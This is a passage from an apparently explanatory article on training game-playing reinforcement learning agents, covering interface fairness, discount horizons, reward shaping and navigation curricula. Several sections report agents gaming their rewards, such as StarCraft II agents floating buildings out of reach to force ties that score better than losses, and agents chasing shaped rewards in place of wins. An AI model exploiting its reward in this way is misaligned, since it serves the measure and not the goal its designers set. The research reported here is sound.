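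Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the matches.

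A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong, called the debate about action rates misguided. The player argued that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. That is a fair objection to treating StarCraft as a pure test of strategy, but human players must also carry out their decisions with a mouse, and AlphaStar did not have to.

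MaNa won a rematch in January 2019 against a version of AlphaStar with a camera. The agent may have lost because of the camera, or because this version had trained for only half as long as the earlier one. Korzekwa also suggests that the agent may always have had an obvious weakness, which MaNa had now found. One game is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

DeepMind (2019) says that the final AlphaStar plays under the same kind of constraints as people, with a camera and stricter action limits. The new limit allows fewer than half as many actions in five seconds as the old one, although the two limits count actions differently. TLO, who advised on the limits, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". He co-wrote the paper, so his judgment isn't independent, but he had also lost to the first version and could compare the two.

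### Handicapping the Quake agents

Jaderberg and colleagues measured the advantages their Quake agents had over people, then removed some of those advantages. After an opponent came into view, the agents attempted a tag in 258 ms on average and people in 559 ms. For successful tags, the averages were 233 ms and 627 ms. The agents hit with 80% of their attempts and people with 48%. These times only approximate reaction time, because a player may already be facing the right way when an opponent appears.

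To test how much accuracy mattered, the team discarded a random share of the agents' tags without retraining the agents. The opponents were two of the game's scripted bots, set to the middle of five skill levels. Reducing accuracy from 80% to 40%, a little below the human figure, cut the agents' win rate from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did, although their average margin in flags was about the same.

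The team used the same method to slow the agents down, since discarding attempts delays the first successful tag. The agents' win rate stayed at 100% when they took up to 375 ms on average to tag, but fell to 85% at 448 ms. This is a weak test of reaction time because the agents still saw and moved at full speed, and 448 ms is well short of the 627 ms that people took. The bots were also such easy opponents that the agents could have lost part of their advantage without losing any games.

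However, without retraining, the agents kept playing as if their aim were still good. Agents that had learned with poor aim might have found other ways to win, so the tests set a lower limit on how well handicapped agents could play.

A later experiment in *Capture the Flag* (2019) fixed most of these problems. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 ms late, a delay comparable to the reaction times of people who play video games. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players 12%. Testers who were looking for weaknesses won 30%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as people did, so better shooting probably does not explain their wins.

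### Detecting an unfair interface

Match records can show signs of an unfair interface before anyone runs an experiment. The agent may win matches by winning fights it should lose given its numbers or position. It may issue orders fastest in combat, when people slow down. It may also react sooner than people can, or control several battles at once with equal precision. Averages over a whole match can hide these signs, as they did with AlphaStar.

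Each suspected advantage calls for its own handicap test:

- For accuracy, discard some of the agent's shots or make them miss.
- For reaction time, delay what the agent sees and train it again with the delay in place.
- For bursts of speed, cap the number of actions over a few seconds, because a cap per minute lets the agent save its actions for a battle.
- For a wider view, add a camera and give the new agent as much training as the old one.

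An agent that still beats people without an advantage it had in training did not need that advantage to win. If it starts losing games, it may depend on the advantage or may not have adapted to playing without it. Finding out which requires retraining the agent without the advantage, which takes a lot of compute for an agent the size of AlphaStar.

Some recent proposals set the limits in advance. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that in 2026 Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the AI would see the game only through a camera, and would react and click no faster than an average person. It would learn by reading and experimenting, without training data made for the game.

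These limits address most of the complaints about AlphaStar's first version, and matching an average person is a stricter standard than matching a professional. They do not specify how accurately the AI may click, and a limit on the average click rate would still allow bursts of fast clicking. A news search in early December 2026 found no report of the match, so it is unclear whether it took place.

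## Training when the only certain reward is the final result

The experimenter has to decide what to reward. In Space Invaders, the running score can serve as the reward because it rises with every alien the player shoots. Go has no running score, only a winner, but a game lasts only about 150 moves. A Dota 2 match also ends in a win or a loss, but only after each hero has taken about 20,000 steps.

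Researchers call feedback this rare a sparse reward, and the term covers two separate problems. The agent may never reach a reward, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Or it may reach rewards regularly but be unable to tell which of its many actions earned them, which is the credit assignment problem. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. In Skiing, the player races downhill through a series of gates, and every run ends with a reward, however badly the agent skis. Each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game applies the penalties only at the end of the run.

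Most competitive games resemble the Atari game Skiing, because a match usually has a winner even if both sides play badly. Generals.io is an exception at the start of training, because two players moving at random hardly ever capture a base. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the bases a few cells apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. Once matches regularly end in a win, the problem of credit assignment remains.

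### The discount horizon

The discount factor γ limits how much credit an early action can get for a late reward, since a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its value. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a length of game time, the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the time each step takes. The weights 1, γ, γ², … decline smoothly, and a reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its value. The weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), the same total as if the agent counted every reward within the horizon in full and ignored the rest.

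A Dota 2 step takes 0.133 seconds, so a discount factor of γ = 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. At the first step of a 20,000-step game, a win is then worth 0.9993²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its full value, which is less than a millionth. A 14-minute horizon raises that to about 4%.

| Agent | γ | Horizon | Steps in a match | Weight of the result at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake agents | 0.99 | 6.7 seconds | 4,500 | About 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
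| OpenAI Five, 180-second horizon | 0.9993 | 3 minutes | 20,000 | Less than one millionth |
| OpenAI Five, end of training | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 20,000 | About 4% |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | 1 | Unlimited | About 730 | 100% |

OpenAI began training with a horizon of 60 seconds and lengthened it in stages to 840. To test whether a longer horizon helps, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several horizons, including the original as a control. Longer horizons produced more wins against the starting agent, even among the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains shrank towards the top of that range.

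The last increase in the horizon may not have mattered much. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. The second agent's horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won more than 98% of its matches against OpenAI Five.

The drawback of a long horizon is that the return for each action includes more of what happens later, including luck and other players' mistakes. The best discount factor therefore depends on the game. For one agent design tested on Atari, *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that γ = 0.95 worked best on Seaquest and Breakout, which is a horizon of little more than a second at the usual 15 decisions a second. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) reports that Skiing needs a discount of at least about 1 − 1/500, a horizon of roughly half a minute. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues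 had their agent choose among discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999 for each game as it trained, and it was the first to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the suite.

The horizon determines how much a distant result counts, but the agent still has to connect that result with actions it took half an hour earlier. OpenAI Five did this through its value estimate. The training system cut matches into segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and most segments ended before the match did. For those segments, the system used the network's own value estimate in place of the rest of the match. Results therefore improved the estimates for the closing minutes first, and those estimates became the targets for earlier segments, back to the opening.

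A good value estimate can reward or penalise an action within seconds. Berner and colleagues similarly trained a separate network output to predict the winner, and applied it to their first match against the world champions. The predicted chance of winning dropped about five minutes in, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes, and reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five killed three of the champions' heroes in a row. The match lasted another 20 minutes.

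### Reward shaping that keeps the goal

Early in training the value estimate is poor, so many teams use reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards for things that usually lead to a win. The agent can then learn to collect these rewards instead of winning. For example, if a Generals.io agent got a fixed bonus for every cell it captured, it could earn a high total reward by losing and retaking the same cells all game.

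Potential-based shaping avoids this. The experimenter chooses a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising a state s is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a match of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in the middle cancel. If the experimenter sets the potential of a finished match to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting position, not on the agent's actions. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a competitive game this is true against any opponent, so Nash equilibria don't change either.

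In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) used this method in an earlier Generals.io agent. Their potential compared the player's land, army and castles (cells that produce troops) with the opponent's, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each comparison was the logarithm of the ratio between the two players' totals, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes the potential symmetric, so having twice the opponent's land adds as much as having half as much land subtracts.

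Suppose γ = 1, the players start level, and the agent builds a lead with a potential of 0.6 before it wins. It collects 0.6 while building the lead, then on the final move gets 1 for the win and loses 0.6 as the potential returns to zero. The total is still 1, but the agent receives 0.6 of it earlier, closer to the actions that earned it.

This guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach in a game of this size. Shaping can still greatly affect what an agent learns in the time available. When trained without shaping, Straka and Schmid's agent soon concentrated on gathering an army and attacking, a strategy that experienced players could fend off. With shaping, the agent built up an advantage and took fewer risks.

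### OpenAI Five's reward table

Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but state that its guarantee does not apply to these rewards. Team members who knew Dota 2 well chose the reward amounts at the start of the project and changed them little afterwards. The main rewards were as follows.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 | Every hero on the team |
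| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward the agent already gets for the gold and experience a kill brings. The reward for destroying a barracks exceeds the reward for winning, partly because of a correction for game time. Heroes grow so powerful that the late game produces far more gold and kills than the opening, and the agent would have learned mostly from the late game. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After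 half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5.

OpenAI used two further adjustments that make sense only in a contest between teams. One subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. Without this, both teams could earn high rewards by quietly collecting gold, and the match would become a mixed game like Joust, in which the players' interests partly coincide. The subtraction cancels the reward for gold when every hero on both sides earns the same amount.

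The other adjustment shared rewards within a team. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps the full reward. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2.

OpenAI wanted τ to end at 1, with rewards fully shared, because heroes should act for the good of the team. But full sharing makes credit assignment harder, since a hero that did nothing useful is rewarded for a teammate's good move. OpenAI therefore started τ at 0.3 and raised it during training. Short experiments supported starting low. A value of 0 worked best at the very beginning, and 0.5 was ahead by the middle of the test. The experiments covered only early training, so it is still a hypothesis that 1 is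 best later.

Reward sharing can also interact with the game's rules. In OpenAI's second training run, the agents got worse when they began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. They started improving again after the researchers banned it. The original run did not have this problem, but in that run the item became available only after team spirit had reached 1. The researchers suspect that the item changing hands made individual rewards too erratic for the agent to predict.

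Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone, with a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system, with random play set at 0. A simple scripted opponent rated about 100, and the version that beat the world champions rated 254. The agent trained on wins and losses alone reached 155, which surprised them. It learned much more slowly than an agent with shaped rewards. It played the opening poorly but coordinated fights well towards the end, as one might expect if credit spreads backwards from the result. The run showed that an agent can learn Dota 2 from the result alone, but it was too small to show how far such an agent could improve.

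### How shaping goes wrong

Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for deathmatches in the first-person shooter Doom, where a player's score is kills minus suicides. A kill requires finding an enemy, aiming and hitting it with a slow rocket, so Lample and Chaplot added small rewards for picking up useful items and penalties for losing health or ammunition. Badly chosen rewards often cause strange behaviour during play.

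The ammunition penalty had failed with an earlier version of the network. The agents fired constantly so that they would hit any enemy who walked into the line of fire. A small penalty did not stop them, and with a large one they never fired at all. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents could not detect enemies reliably, in which case no penalty could have taught them when to shoot. They then trained the network both to play and to predict whether an enemy was on the screen. Performance improved greatly, and the final agent still had a penalty for shooting.

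In Dota 2, OpenAI's agents at one stage moved as a group of five in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, and fought whoever they met. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. OpenAI then assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from a hero's reward for every second it spent outside its lane. In a later test, the assignments made little difference, so they may have been unnecessary.

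A less visible failure occurs when the shaped reward stops tracking wins. While debugging, a member of OpenAI's team found that setting 128 of the network's learned values to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had never found this improvement. An experimenter who monitors only the shaped reward would miss such a gap, so measuring the win rate against fixed opponents is also useful.

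Atari researchers can run into a similar problem when they alter the score. Many clip rewards, limiting them to between −1 and 1, so that one network can learn games with very different scoring. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, an agent cannot learn Skiing this way. This is probably because clipping erases differences in the size of the final penalty, the only thing that distinguishes a good run from a bad one.

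### Evolving the rewards in Quake

Jaderberg and colleagues avoided setting the reward amounts by hand in Quake Capture the Flag, but first tried two simpler approaches. An agent that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw learned nothing. An agent trained on Quake's own points system improved but levelled off below strong human players. In that system, a player gets 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying it and 1 for picking it up.

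The failure of the win-or-loss agent is weaker evidence against sparse rewards than it seems. Its discount factor was 0.99, so 30 seconds before the end of a match, the result was discounted to about 1% of its value. Beginners also rarely capture a flag, so many early matches would have been draws with a reward of 0. The agent probably had too few results to learn from and a horizon too short to use the ones it got.

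The successful method had two levels. At the inner level, each agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal rewards. At the outer level, population-based training selected and modified those rewards according to which agents won matches. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers created 30 agents, each with its own table of rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or being tagged. They fixed whether each event started out good or bad, and drew the initial sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. They also gave each agent its own learning rate and other training settings.
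2. The agents played five-minute matches, two against two. Whenever one of the 13 events occurred, an agent looked it up in its own table and received that amount as its reward.
3. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another from the population. It used their match records to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. A 70% threshold on this estimate determined whether the weaker agent was replaced.
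4. A replaced agent copied the better agent's network, reward table and training settings. Each copied reward and most of the copied settings then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down.
5. The new version played 1,000 matches before it could change again, so that learning had time to show whether the changes helped.

Match results never entered an agent's reward directly. They affected training only because agents with unhelpful rewards lost matches and were overwritten. Every agent's teammates and opponents also came from the same population of agents.

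The evolved rewards changed during training, whereas a fixed table would have had to suit both beginners and experts. Early on, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. At about the same time, the agents defended their home base more often.

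The full agent played much better than strong human players, but it also had a more elaborate memory than the agent with Quake's points, and it trained against a population instead of itself. Comparing two intermediate versions that differed only in their rewards is a fairer test of evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of agents collect flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents. The version with Quake's points averaged 14 flags a match, and the version with evolved rewards averaged 23. This is good evidence that the evolved rewards helped, though only for finding and carrying flags.

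With this method, someone still has to list the events, and the experimenter has to train 30 agents at once. Jaderberg and colleagues also note that selection is greedy, favouring rewards that help agents win now over those that might help later, and that the agents tend to become alike.

### Superhuman play on wins and losses alone

Straka and colleagues trained the 2026 Generals.io agent, which beat the two strongest human players, without intermediate rewards. The discount factor γ was 1, so the outcome of a match counted in full for every move.

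The agent's success was unexpected because Straka and Schmid had relied on shaping a year earlier. Their agent first imitated moves from 16,320 games between people, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A version trained with shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 games against one trained without it. This probably overstates the benefit of shaping, because against an agent that only imitated people, the shaped version won 73.6% of games and the unshaped version 68.8%. The wider head-to-head margin may be due largely to the shaped version's ability to withstand the reckless attacks that the unshaped version had learned.

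The 2026 team tested shaping again in a controlled experiment on smaller maps of 18 by 18 cells. They trained eight agents, four with the win-or-loss reward alone and four with potential-based shaping on land and army. Each agent trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, and each shaped agent shared a random seed with one unshaped agent. They then played the agents against one another and computed Elo ratings, in which a lead of 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of games.

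On average, the shaped agents were behind for roughly the first seven hours, led by about 150 points after 24 hours, and led by about 90 after 48 hours. At 48 hours, two of the four pairs were level, but in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. The best agent without shaping was stronger than two of the shaped ones.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage of shaping would shrink further with more training, and their final agent had about ten times as much experience as the agents in this test. The average supports this, but there were only four pairs, and in two of them the gap showed no sign of closing. Nobody trained a shaped agent at full scale, so shaping might have made the final agent even stronger.

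The two projects are easier to reconcile given how much computation each used. The 2025 agent trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor. The 2026 agent trained for seven days on four, with a much faster simulator, and won 22 of 23 games against its predecessor, losing one to a connection failure. Shaping seems to help when computation is limited. Potential-based shaping on land and army is worth using for an experimenter with one processor and a day or two. Someone with a month of processor time can reasonably reward only the final result, which avoids having to decide in advance what good play looks like.

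That advice may not extend to longer games. A Dota 2 match has about 27 times as many steps as a Generals.io match. The closest evidence for Dota 2 is OpenAI's small training run that rewarded only wins and losses, and it ended well below professional level.

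## Teaching navigation before tactics

An agent learns tactics, such as when to attack and where to aim, by trying them against an opponent. On a large map, it must first find that opponent, or an objective such as a flag or enemy base, and a beginner that presses buttons at random rarely does. Rewards for winning, or even for hitting an enemy, do not help an agent that never earns them. Experimenters therefore usually have to change the training so that the agent learns to navigate before it learns tactics.

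### The odds of a first success

To capture a flag in Quake, a player must reach the opposing base, touch the flag to pick it up, carry it home, and run into its own flag, which must still be there. Imagine a beginner with a 5% chance of managing each step in a match, once it has completed the step before. Its chance of completing all four is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

or one match in 160,000. Each of the Quake agents trained by Jaderberg and colleagues played about 450,000 matches. At this rate, an agent would capture a flag about three times in its entire training.

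Now suppose the agent can practise each step until it succeeds 90% of the time before moving on to the next. It first completes the first step after 20 matches on average. Because the earlier steps still fail 10% of the time, it then needs about 22 matches to complete the second step for the first time, 25 for the third and 27 for the fourth. The total is about 94 matches, plus the practice between steps. Experimenters have shortened training in this way by training separate networks for separate steps, starting the agent close to its goal, weakening the opponent, or having the agent copy people who already know the way.

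The long chain of steps also gives the agent less practice in tactics. If it meets an enemy in only one match out of twenty, it gets a twentieth of the shooting practice it would get if it always met one, and it uses the rest of its training compute on failed attempts to navigate.

In Go, even two players who place stones at random finish with a board that the rules can score, and White usually receives a bonus that includes half a point, which prevents ties. A program that starts from random play therefore has a win or a loss to learn from in its first game.

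Most Atari games also give rewards early, but a few do not. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) compares agents on ten games that researchers consider especially hard. The scores for Rainbow, the successor to DQN, are medians of five runs after 200 million frames of training.

| Game | Random play | Rainbow | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 17,143 | 16,927 |
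| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 30 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 100 | 69,571 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Beam Rider, a space shooter, random shots hit something, and Rainbow can learn from those hits. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road and can only move up or down. Random play never gets across, but an agent that favours "up" soon does, so a game where random play scores zero is not necessarily hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the first key takes about 70 correct decisions, and in Private Eye, picking up a gun needed to solve the case takes about 600.

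The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge never change, so an agent that has found the key once can try to repeat the route. In this respect, even Montezuma's Revenge is easier than capture the flag in Quake, where the agents played every match on a newly generated map.

### Separate networks for exploring and fighting

When Lample and Chaplot trained a single network to play Doom deathmatches, it became a "camper", staying in one area and waiting for enemies to arrive. They then divided the work between an action network, which learned to fight, and a navigation network, which trained on a map without enemies and could only move forward, turn left or turn right. The navigation network received a reward for picking up an item, a penalty for walking on lava, and a small reward proportional to the distance covered since the last step, which discouraged it from turning in circles. During a match, it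 took over whenever the action network detected no enemy on screen or the agent had run out of ammunition.

To measure what the navigation network contributed, Lample and Chaplot ran the agent with and without it for 15 minutes on each map against Doom's built-in bots. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the result without the navigation network.

| Where the agent played | Items collected | Kills | Deaths |
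|---|---|---|---|
| One small, familiar map | 14 → 46 | 167 → 138 | 36 → 25 |
| Ten training maps (average) | 52.9 → 92.2 | 43.0 → 66.8 | 15.2 → 14.6 |
| Three unfamiliar maps (average) | 62.3 → 94.7 | 32.0 → 43.0 | 10.0 → 6.0 |

On the small map, there were so many bots that the agent did not need to look for them. Exploring reduced its kills, but it also died less often because it found more health packs. On the other maps, the agent started with only a pistol and had to find better weapons, and the navigation network raised its kills by 55% on the training maps and 34% on the unfamiliar ones.

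The agent's competition record is weaker evidence. According to *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018), Lample and Chaplot entered it as Arnold in a 2016 contest between Doom bots, and it came second both on a known map and on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar maps it died only five times, while the winner died 83 times. But Arnold was hard-coded to crouch constantly, so rivals that could not aim up or down kept missing it.

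In 2017, the organisers disabled crouching, and Arnold's designers replaced the navigation network with a rule that made the agent run straight ahead after standing still for about a second. The new version won on the unfamiliar maps by 275 points to 273. This does not prove that the network had been unnecessary, since the 2017 maps were much smaller and the bots met more often.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Doom using Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2018), Papoudakis, Chatzidimitriou and Mitkas repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and another way of switching between networks. On two unfamiliar maps, adding a navigation network raised average kills from 5.0 to 5.9 on one and from 10.2 to 12.9 on the other. It did not help on the four maps where the networks had trained, and on one of them kills fell from 14.7 to 7.6. The fighting network had already learned to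 get around those maps without help. A separate navigation network therefore seems most useful on maps the agent has not seen.

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) tested how much engineering tricks add to a standard DQN agent in three games. In a Doom deathmatch, splitting navigation from combat raised the average score from less than one to about three. In their view, splitting tasks helps because each task is simpler and learning one no longer overwrites what the network knows about the other.

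In a football simulator, researchers trained one network for play with the ball and another for play without it. This did not improve on a single network, possibly because each network learned from only part of the experience and the two shared nothing. Another possible reason is that football players have no trouble finding the opponent. In Minecraft, where an agent must collect and craft a series of items to reach a diamond, using a separate network for each item and adding extra rewards raised the average score only from 3.8 to 4.5. The score rose to 33.5 when scripts handled the crafting steps that need an exact sequence of actions.

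### Starting close to the enemy

A simpler way to shorten the search is to move the starting positions. In an official match of Generals.io, the two bases are at least 17 steps apart. Straka and colleagues began training with the bases much closer together and drew the distance at random from a range that widened in stages:

| Stage | Steps between the bases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
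| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 | 17–28 |

To reach the next stage, the agent had to win at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. The standard error of the win rate over that many games is about two percentage points, so an agent with a true win rate of 50% would almost never pass.

An opponent that moves at random does not defend its base on purpose and rarely threatens anyone else's. An agent that fails to beat it has usually failed to find or take the base before turn 2,048, when the game ends in a draw. The test therefore measures navigation, although the agent is also learning to fight because it trains against a current copy of itself. The distance ranges of successive stages overlap, so each new stage includes some distances the agent already knows.

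Starting the agent close to the base does not change the rules or the reward. Unlike a badly chosen intermediate reward, it cannot train the agent to pursue a goal other than winning, and the final stage uses the same distances as real matches. The early stages could still teach bad habits that the agent later has to unlearn, such as rushing at a base that is always nearby. Straka and colleagues did not ablate the curriculum, so it is unclear how much time it saved or whether five stages were better than three. The method also requires control over starting positions, which is easy in a purpose-built simulator but may be impossible in a commercial game.

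The same idea would work for the imaginary flag capture. If the agent starts near its own base, carrying the flag, it only has to complete the last step, which has a 5% chance of success, so it succeeds once in 20 matches instead of once in 160,000. The experimenter can then move the starting point back to the enemy base, and finally to the agent's own base.

### Weaker opponents

*Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (Wu and Tian, 2017) describes F1, the bot that beat Arnold by 559 points to 413 on the known map in 2016. F1 did not learn to play sensibly when Wu and Tian trained it directly on the competition map against eight of the game's built-in bots. They started again on a flat square with four pillars and weakened the bots, using eight levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a bot had a speed of 0.2, 40 health points and a pistol.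 At the hardest, it had a speed of 1.0, 100 health points and a rocket launcher.

The system ran many copies of the game at once and picked a level for each at random. When the agent scored more than ten points in a game, harder levels became more likely, and otherwise easier ones did. Agents from later stages played better against strong bots and still played well against weak ones. On the hardest level of the flat map, the same algorithm also learned without this curriculum, but more slowly.

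A slow enemy with little health is easier to hit but no easier to find, so the handicaps alone would not have solved the navigation problem. The open map solved part of it. When Wu and Tian moved the agent to the competition map, they doubled the number of bots from 8 to 16 so that it would meet more of them, and they penalised it for each action that barely moved it. After training, they also added a few hand-written rules, for example to free the bot when it got stuck. F1's victory is therefore evidence for the combination of these methods, not for the handicaps in particular.

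Weaker opponents also make the final result more informative. In StarCraft II, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that a reward for winning alone worked about as well as a hand-made reward against weak built-in opponents, but poorly against a strong one. A beginner that loses every game learns as little from the results as one that draws every game. In the football simulator, gradually raising the opponent's difficulty was the only change that helped in the tests by Kanervisto and colleagues. Self-play has a similar effect without a difficulty setting, because a beginner plays against another beginner. However, the two can still fail to find each other.

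### Copying people first

Recorded human games show every step from the opening to the win, so an agent trained to predict a player's next action learns those steps before it earns any reward. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 StarCraft II games by players of every level, fewer than 1% of whom were top players. The most common action in these games was moving the camera, at 43% of the total, so much of what an agent learns by imitating them is where to look.

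AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and that alone was enough to beat the built-in Elite opponent in most games. The agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained from scratch in 2017 never beat the easiest built-in opponent. The two projects used very different networks, so imitation does not explain the whole gap. But the human games taught AlphaStar to construct buildings, raise armies and attack, and it could then improve on those skills.

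The Doom competition offers a smaller example. Marvin, which won on the known map in 2017 by 248 points to 245, trained on recordings of human games before it practised against bots. Wydmuch and colleagues note that it was not especially accurate and took more hits than any other bot, yet it died least often because it kept collecting medical kits and armour. It may have learned this habit from the recordings, but nobody trained a version without them to check.

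Starting an agent's training by copying recorded games requires a large archive of games by competent players, in roughly the current version of the game. This step is not always necessary. The 2025 Generals.io agent began by copying expert games, but its successor, which saw none, beat it almost every time.

### What the Quake agents learned first

Jaderberg and colleagues did not arrange any lessons by hand, so their experiment shows the order in which agents learn when training does not impose one. To test what an agent had learned, they listed 200 yes-or-no facts about a match, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag or had recently seen its teammate, and trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeded, the network must have held that information.

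The agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It learned about tagging and its teammate's situation later. After 45,000 matches, information about whether a teammate held the flag was spread across many units of the network, but by about 200,000 matches a single unit signalled it.

The agents' behaviour also changed during training, according to a separate analysis that sorted short stretches of play into 32 recurring patterns. Early on, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became prominent near the end.

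The network also had a memory that it could write to and read from during a match. The places it recalled most often changed during training, and by the end they were the entrances to the two bases. These are useful to remember on a map the agent has never seen, because everything it has to fetch or protect is inside the bases.

This order fits the chain of steps in a flag capture, but it has more than one possible cause. Early in training, the agents' evolved rewards put a large weight on picking up the flag, which would have led them to learn about the flag sooner. The classifier also detects only whether information is present, not whether the agent uses it, so it could show that an agent knows where its teammate is long before the agent plays as part of a team.

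### Telling a lost agent from a weak one

An agent that cannot find its opponents can look competent on the usual measures. Wydmuch and colleagues found that the 2016 Doom bots aimed and shot well but explored poorly. On the larger maps, they often circled the same spot until a target appeared, and they did not chase opponents who left their field of view. The kill-to-death ratio hides this problem because a bot that waits in a corner rarely dies. Lample and Chaplot therefore also reported the number of kills.

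Repeated draws are another sign that an agent hasn't learned to attack. In the 2017 StarCraft II experiments, games ended in a tie after 30 minutes. The most successful agent trained on results alone avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings off the ground, which one of the game's three races can do, and floating them out of the enemy's reach. Because a tie scored 0 and a loss −1, its average reward made it appear to be improving. Agents trained on the game's running score instead learned to leave their workers mining and build nothing else.

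Waiting can also be a tactic. Some Quake agents waited in the opponents' base, as human players do, and they had to cross the map to get there.

A few measurements separate the two problems:

- The share of matches that end with a winner before the time limit. If it stays near zero, the agent has almost no results to learn from, whatever its average reward.
- The time until the agent first meets an enemy or touches a flag, and how much of the map it has visited by then.
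- The result of the same agent when it starts next to the enemy. If it wins from there but not from the normal distance, more combat training is unlikely to help.
- Its score on an unfamiliar map. A fighting network can learn its way around a few training maps and hide the weakness until the map changes.

### What recent agents still need

Most techniques from the Doom competitions are no longer used. The 2026 Generals.io agent explores, fights and defends with one network of about 15 million parameters. It trains without the human games, intermediate rewards and population of training partners that its predecessor needed a year earlier. The start-distance curriculum remains, because the agent still needs a first win to learn from.

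For a new competitive game, moving the starting positions is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and leaves the goal unchanged. If the experimenter cannot control them, a smaller map and weaker opponents are the closest substitute. Imitation is worth the effort when the chain of steps is as long as StarCraft's and good recordings exist. Splitting the network is now mainly an option for projects with small budgets whose agents will play on maps they have not seen.

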